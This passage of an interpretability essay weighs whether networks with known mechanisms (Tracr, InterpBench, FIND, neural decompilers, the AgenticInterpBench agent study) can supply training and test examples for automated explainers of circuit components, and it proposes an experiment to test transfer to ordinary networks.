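If there are only a few dozen verified cases, they are best used for testing, since training signals can come from elsewhere and errors in a test set don't cancel out. A test set can also be useful when it is far too small for training. If an explainer gets 5 of 25 groups right, the margin of error is wide but still rules out good performance.

A group could collect enough verified feature descriptions for training, calibration and testing, starting with the test set. For circuits, it would make sense to reserve all the current cases for testing and calibration, with different circuits for each.

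The group could partly make up for the shortage by rotating the test circuit. It would train on five circuits, test on the sixth, and repeat until it has tested on every circuit once, except that it would hold out the two indirect-object circuits together. Every description then serves for both training and testing, but never in the same run. If the researchers keep changing their method in response to the scores, they will still gradually fit it to these six circuits, so they should set at least one aside until they have finished.

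## Can networks built to have a known mechanism supply the missing examples?

Researchers can avoid the slow analysis of finished circuits by choosing a mechanism first and building a network that carries it out. These networks could in principle provide thousands of role descriptions, far more than the published circuits do.

### Compiling a program into a network

RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, the design behind current language models. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

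```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise. The second lets each position read from itself and all earlier positions, and the third averages the marks over those positions. For the input "x a c x", the program gives:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
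| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first works out which values each variable can take. It then turns each operation on single tokens into a feed-forward block, and each "select" followed by "aggregate" into an attention head. Finally, it puts these components in order and fills in their weights. In this example, a feed-forward block computes the marks, and a head in the next layer spreads its attention evenly over the tokens so far. At "c", the head gives a third of its attention to each of three tokens, so its output is $(1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3$. The network stores 14 numbers for each token. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.

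This gives two role descriptions, "marks whether the current token is x" and "averages the marks over all tokens so far". Neither needs experimental confirmation, because Tracr set the weights to perform exactly these roles.

Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones, though. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, whereas many features share the same dimensions in a trained network. An explainer could learn to interpret compiled weights without learning anything useful about trained ones.

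### Training a network to keep its circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a set of 86 networks, to combine known circuits with more natural weights. They matched each component of a compiled network to a component of a larger, untrained network, then trained the larger one by gradient descent to use its components in the same way. All but one of the 86 come from RASP programs, 26 of which GPT-4 wrote, and the other implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

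The training method relies on swaps. Let $\text{Int}(M, b, s, V)$ be the output of network $M$ on a base input $b$ when component $V$ has the activation it would have on a source input $s$. Let $H$ be the compiled network, $L$ the one in training, $\Pi(V)$ the component of $L$ matched to $V$, $U$ a component of $L$ outside the circuit, and $y_b$ the correct output for $b$. Training reduces three losses in turn, where $\ell$ measures the difference between two outputs:

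$$\ell\big(\text{Int}(H,b,s,V),\ \text{Int}(L,b,s,\Pi(V))\big)$$

$$\ell\big(y_b,\ \text{Int}(L,b,s,U)\big)$$

$$\ell\big(y_b,\ L(b)\big)$$

When the fraction program has "x a c" as the base and "a a c" as the source, replacing the base's marks with the source's lowers the compiled network's output at "c" from 1/3 to 0. The first loss trains the new network to output 0 too when we make the same swap in its matching block. The second trains it to keep outputting 1/3 when the swap affects a component outside the circuit, and the third trains it to output 1/3 when there is no swap. Gupta and colleagues found that an earlier method, which lacked the second loss, let components outside the circuit affect the output.

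They trained the main networks until both kinds of swap had the intended result on every validation example. In 11 of the 17 networks they examined most closely, swapping any circuit component changed the output essentially every time. Swapping a component outside the circuit changed the output at most 9% of the time, and usually never. The weights were also distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than those of a compiled one.

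When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the circuit had large effects. In one network, zeroing such a component changed a median of 75% of outputs. They say this may mean that the specified circuits don't fully describe the trained networks, though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it creates activations the network never normally has.

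The losses also constrain what each component contributes to the output, but not how it computes that contribution. A compiled head is certain to spread its attention evenly over earlier tokens, whereas the matching head in InterpBench could in principle attend differently.

### Functions with known descriptions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of over 2,000 functions with known descriptions, most of which are not neural networks. An automated interpreter investigates each function by choosing inputs and observing outputs. Half of the main set are numeric functions and half are string operations, such as reversing a word. A smaller group imitates parts of language models. In these, the model Vicuna-13B follows an instruction to respond to one concept, such as road transport, or to apply a relation, such as matching a country to its capital, sometimes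 with an exception for one continent.

The table gives success rates, as percentages, for GPT-4, the best interpreter tested. For the code scores, GPT-4 had to write a program that reproduced the function. For the description scores, another language model read GPT-4's description and chose which of three examples belonged to the function, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Functions | Scored on | Given examples only | Own experiments only | Examples and experiments |
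|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Code | – | 33 | – |
| String | Code | – | 23 | – |
| String | Description | – | 82 | – |
| Concepts | Description | 89 | 56 | 89 |
| Relations | Description | 74 | 78 | 92 |

The multiple-choice test is forgiving. On the string functions, GPT-4's descriptions were usually good enough to pick out the right example, even though its code for the same functions was usually wrong. When GPT-4 chose its own inputs for concepts, it tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to arachnids. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, often because it found the general behaviour but missed exceptions.

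FIND would be better training data for descriptions of neurons than for role descriptions, because most of its functions have no internal parts to explain. Schwettmann and colleagues used the known descriptions to train a judge rather than an explainer. They fine-tuned Vicuna to match descriptions with examples, and it did this more accurately than GPT-4.

### Models that learn to recover programs

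A meta-model is a network that takes another network's weights or activations as its input. *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco, Alex and colleagues) trained one on about 4,000 image classifiers, some of which had backdoors. A backdoor makes a classifier give a wrong answer when an image contains an attacker's trigger pattern. Whoever trains a classifier knows whether it has a backdoor, so the correct answers are available without extra work. The meta-model detected backdoors from the weights alone with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were like those in its training data, and it had some success with other triggers.

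These classifiers got their weights by ordinary training, so a model can learn to find at least some facts in such weights. But describing a role requires much more than a yes-or-no answer about whether a backdoor exists. According to Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Langosco and colleagues also used meta-models to generate RASP programs.

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover RASP programs from the weights of transformers compiled from them. They generated random programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr, and trained the decompiler on about 533,000 pairs of weights and programs. The decompiler takes each weight matrix as one token and generates the program step by step. On 1,000 newly generated programs, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its programs gave the same outputs as the originals.

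The share of correct explanations is probably between those two figures. The decompiler's program can produce the same outputs as the original by different steps, in which case it describes the original's components wrongly. But some differences are harmless. In one case, the two programs differed only in how they treated negative numbers, which could never occur at that step.

Some of this success may come from recalling training programs. In a sample of 10,000 of the generated programs, about 60% behaved the same as at least one other program in the data, and about 5% were exact duplicates. A test program could therefore easily be identical or equivalent to one of the 533,000 used for training. Thurnherr and Riesen generated the test set separately, but they don't report removing overlaps or comparing the decompiler with a baseline that copies the nearest training program.

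They also didn't test the decompiler on normally trained networks, whose weights, they point out, are dense and unstructured, while Tracr's are sparse. They add that the decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. The RASP programs it outputs aren't easy to read either, and a person can need several minutes to understand even a short one.

### An agent on 84 known circuits

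Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, added role descriptions to InterpBench. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, covers 84 circuits with 163 components. The researchers traced each component back to the program variable it implements, wrote a short note on its role by hand, and assigned it one of five tags:

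| Tag | What the component does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals | 33 |
| Indicator | Marks whether a token has some property | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

Mappers, combiners and indicators are feed-forward blocks, and aggregators and routers are attention heads. The researchers left out the indirect-object task because an agent might remember the published account.

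The 163 components here are only slightly more than the 143 in Haklay and colleagues' collection, but they provide much more independent evidence because no circuit has more than ten components. With the earlier correction for components of the same circuit, and the same assumed correlation of 0.2, they are worth at least 83 independent components, compared with 17 for the published circuits.

Khan and colleagues tested an agent called HyVE, which runs on an existing language model that was not trained on these circuits. For each component, the agent observes activations, proposes a hypothesis, and tests it by writing and running code for an intervention. If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to three in total. It sees the list of tags only after analysing every component.

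The table gives its scores with four language models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both judged the role and task descriptions, and the lower score counted. The judges agreed fairly well with people on a sample that both rated. The last column gives people's ratings for a circuit in an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B.

| Model running HyVE | Correct tags (%) | Role descriptions (out of 100) | Correct task descriptions (%) | Code runs without errors (%) | Llama roles correct / partly correct (of 10) |
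|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 46 | 63 | 52 | 6 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 | 58 | 75 | 93 | 8 / 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 59 | 83 | 80 | 1 / 2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67 | 25 | 25 | 62 | not tested |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because calling every feed-forward block a mapper and every head an aggregator would get 104 of the 163 tags (64%) right without any experiments. Qwen's score is barely higher.

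Task descriptions can also be right for reasons unrelated to the circuit, because the agent receives five examples of the task's inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. They described the task correctly equally often, about 77% of the time. But Claude Code ran an intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network.

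That leaves the role descriptions as the best measure of whether an agent can interpret components, and the highest score was 59 out of 100. Removing the validation stage lowered the role scores by only one to seven points, so the agent's first hypothesis was often about as good as its last. There is less reason to believe the first hypothesis, though, without an intervention to test it.

The grading also depends on how accurately the program describes the retrained network. For the fraction task, the agent claimed in one description that the head attends mainly to positions with an "x". The description received half marks because, in the reference, the head attends evenly to all earlier positions. That is true of the program and its compiled network but may not be true of the retrained one, so someone would have to inspect the retrained head to know whether the agent's claim was wrong.

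### From known circuits to Llama

The Llama circuit adds three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". A team including Ziyu Yao, one of Khan's co-authors, traced it in a 2025 paper that came out after the reported training cutoffs of the three models tested. Khan and colleagues chose ten components and worked out their roles through interventions on 99 prompts. The reference descriptions are therefore human-verified, and nobody knew them in advance.

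Gemini scored highest on role descriptions for the known circuits, but got only one of the ten Llama components right. Claude scored almost the same on the benchmark and got eight right. Ten components from one circuit are too few for precise estimates. Even if they were independent, eight out of ten would be consistent with a true accuracy from about 49% to 94%. But the gap between Claude and Gemini is large enough to suggest that a good score on known circuits doesn't guarantee a good score on an ordinary circuit.

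This seems to be because four of the ten components look important but aren't needed. For example, when the researchers projected the output of the last feed-forward block onto the vocabulary, the right answer was among the top five tokens in 57% of prompts, but removing the block lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Gemini often treated signals like this as evidence that the component causes the answer. The benchmark rarely allows that mistake, because nearly every component it lists affects the output, and HyVE's standard prompt includes a statement that they all matter.

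Llama also has backup heads. One head carries information about the third number, but disabling it alone has no effect. After the researchers disabled two stronger heads with the same job, disabling this one as well lowered accuracy from 41% to 12%. InterpBench's training leaves little room for backups, because each network's answer has to respond to every swap exactly as the compiled network's does. Each network also performs only one task, so none has a head like the one in GPT-2 that copies names in one circuit and capital letters in another. An explainer trained only on these networks would probably struggle with the same cases that make ordinary circuits hard for people.

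### Are these good training examples?

Known-mechanism networks largely solve the scarcity of examples. Tracr compiles most short programs in under a second. Training an InterpBench network usually takes one to eight hours on a single GPU. Each circuit has about two components, so matching the 1,500 examples in Meng and colleagues' smallest training set would take around 770 InterpBench networks, or roughly 800 to 6,200 GPU hours, which many research groups can afford.

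At that scale, software would probably have to write the descriptions from the programs, and it might produce the same phrase for every "aggregate". The explainer could then reduce its loss by learning the template, just as it can learn a human writer's habits. Paraphrasing would vary the wording, but it can't add roles that the programs don't contain. None of the five tags fits a head that lowers a name's score or one that acts only when another head fails. Khan and colleagues say that their tags aren't meant to cover everything transformer components do.

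Recent evidence suggests that ordinary training sometimes produces RASP-like mechanisms. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method that recovers short programs from small transformers trained normally on formal problems. The method succeeded with networks that also handle inputs longer than those they trained on. If such networks really contain simple programs, compiled examples are a reasonable place to start. The evidence is good for small networks with narrow tasks, but it doesn't show that the parts of a general language model can be separated as cleanly.

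The gap in weights may also be easier to close than the gap in mechanisms. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest adapting their decompiler to compressed Tracr networks, in which gradient descent has learned some of the weights. InterpBench's networks are even closer to ordinary networks. An explainer could also start with more knowledge than Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler, which had only the weights to start from. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability*, a LessWrong post, argues for more work on complex meta-models such as fine-tuned language models. A fine-tuned language model has already learned a good deal about attention heads, so it might only need to learn from the known circuits how to weigh the evidence.

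Gupta and colleagues argue, more modestly, that a method that fails on these small, simple networks won't give faithful results on large ones. I find this argument more convincing, and it supports using the small networks as a first test for any explainer, whether or not they make good training data.

### What would show transfer?

No published experiment appears to have trained a language-model explainer on networks with known mechanisms and then tested its role descriptions on ordinary networks. HyVE's results on Llama aren't such a test, because HyVE wasn't trained on networks like these.

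A direct test would compare two copies of the same language model, one fine-tuned only on known circuits and one not. Both would use the same evidence to describe components of ordinary networks, and people would already have verified those components' roles by intervention. The circuits should be ones that the model couldn't have read about. If the fine-tuned copy did better, the difference would measure the benefit of transfer. Swapping the evidence between components would then show whether the fine-tuned copy did better by reading the evidence or by guessing better.

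It would make sense to start with the ordinary networks that Gupta and colleagues trained on InterpBench's tasks for comparison. These networks have no prescribed circuit, so testing an explainer on them would show whether it can handle naturally learned mechanisms before it also has to handle unfamiliar tasks. Nobody knows the correct descriptions for these networks, but researchers could score an explainer on how well its descriptions predict the results of new interventions.

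The final test would need far more than ten components. A simple comparison would need about 150 independent components for each copy of the explainer to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 75%. The number would be lower if both copies were tested on the same components, and higher if many components came from one circuit. If fine-tuning raised scores on held-out InterpBench circuits but a test of that size showed no gain on ordinary networks, the explainer would probably have learned to recognise RASP programs rather than to interpret circuits in general.
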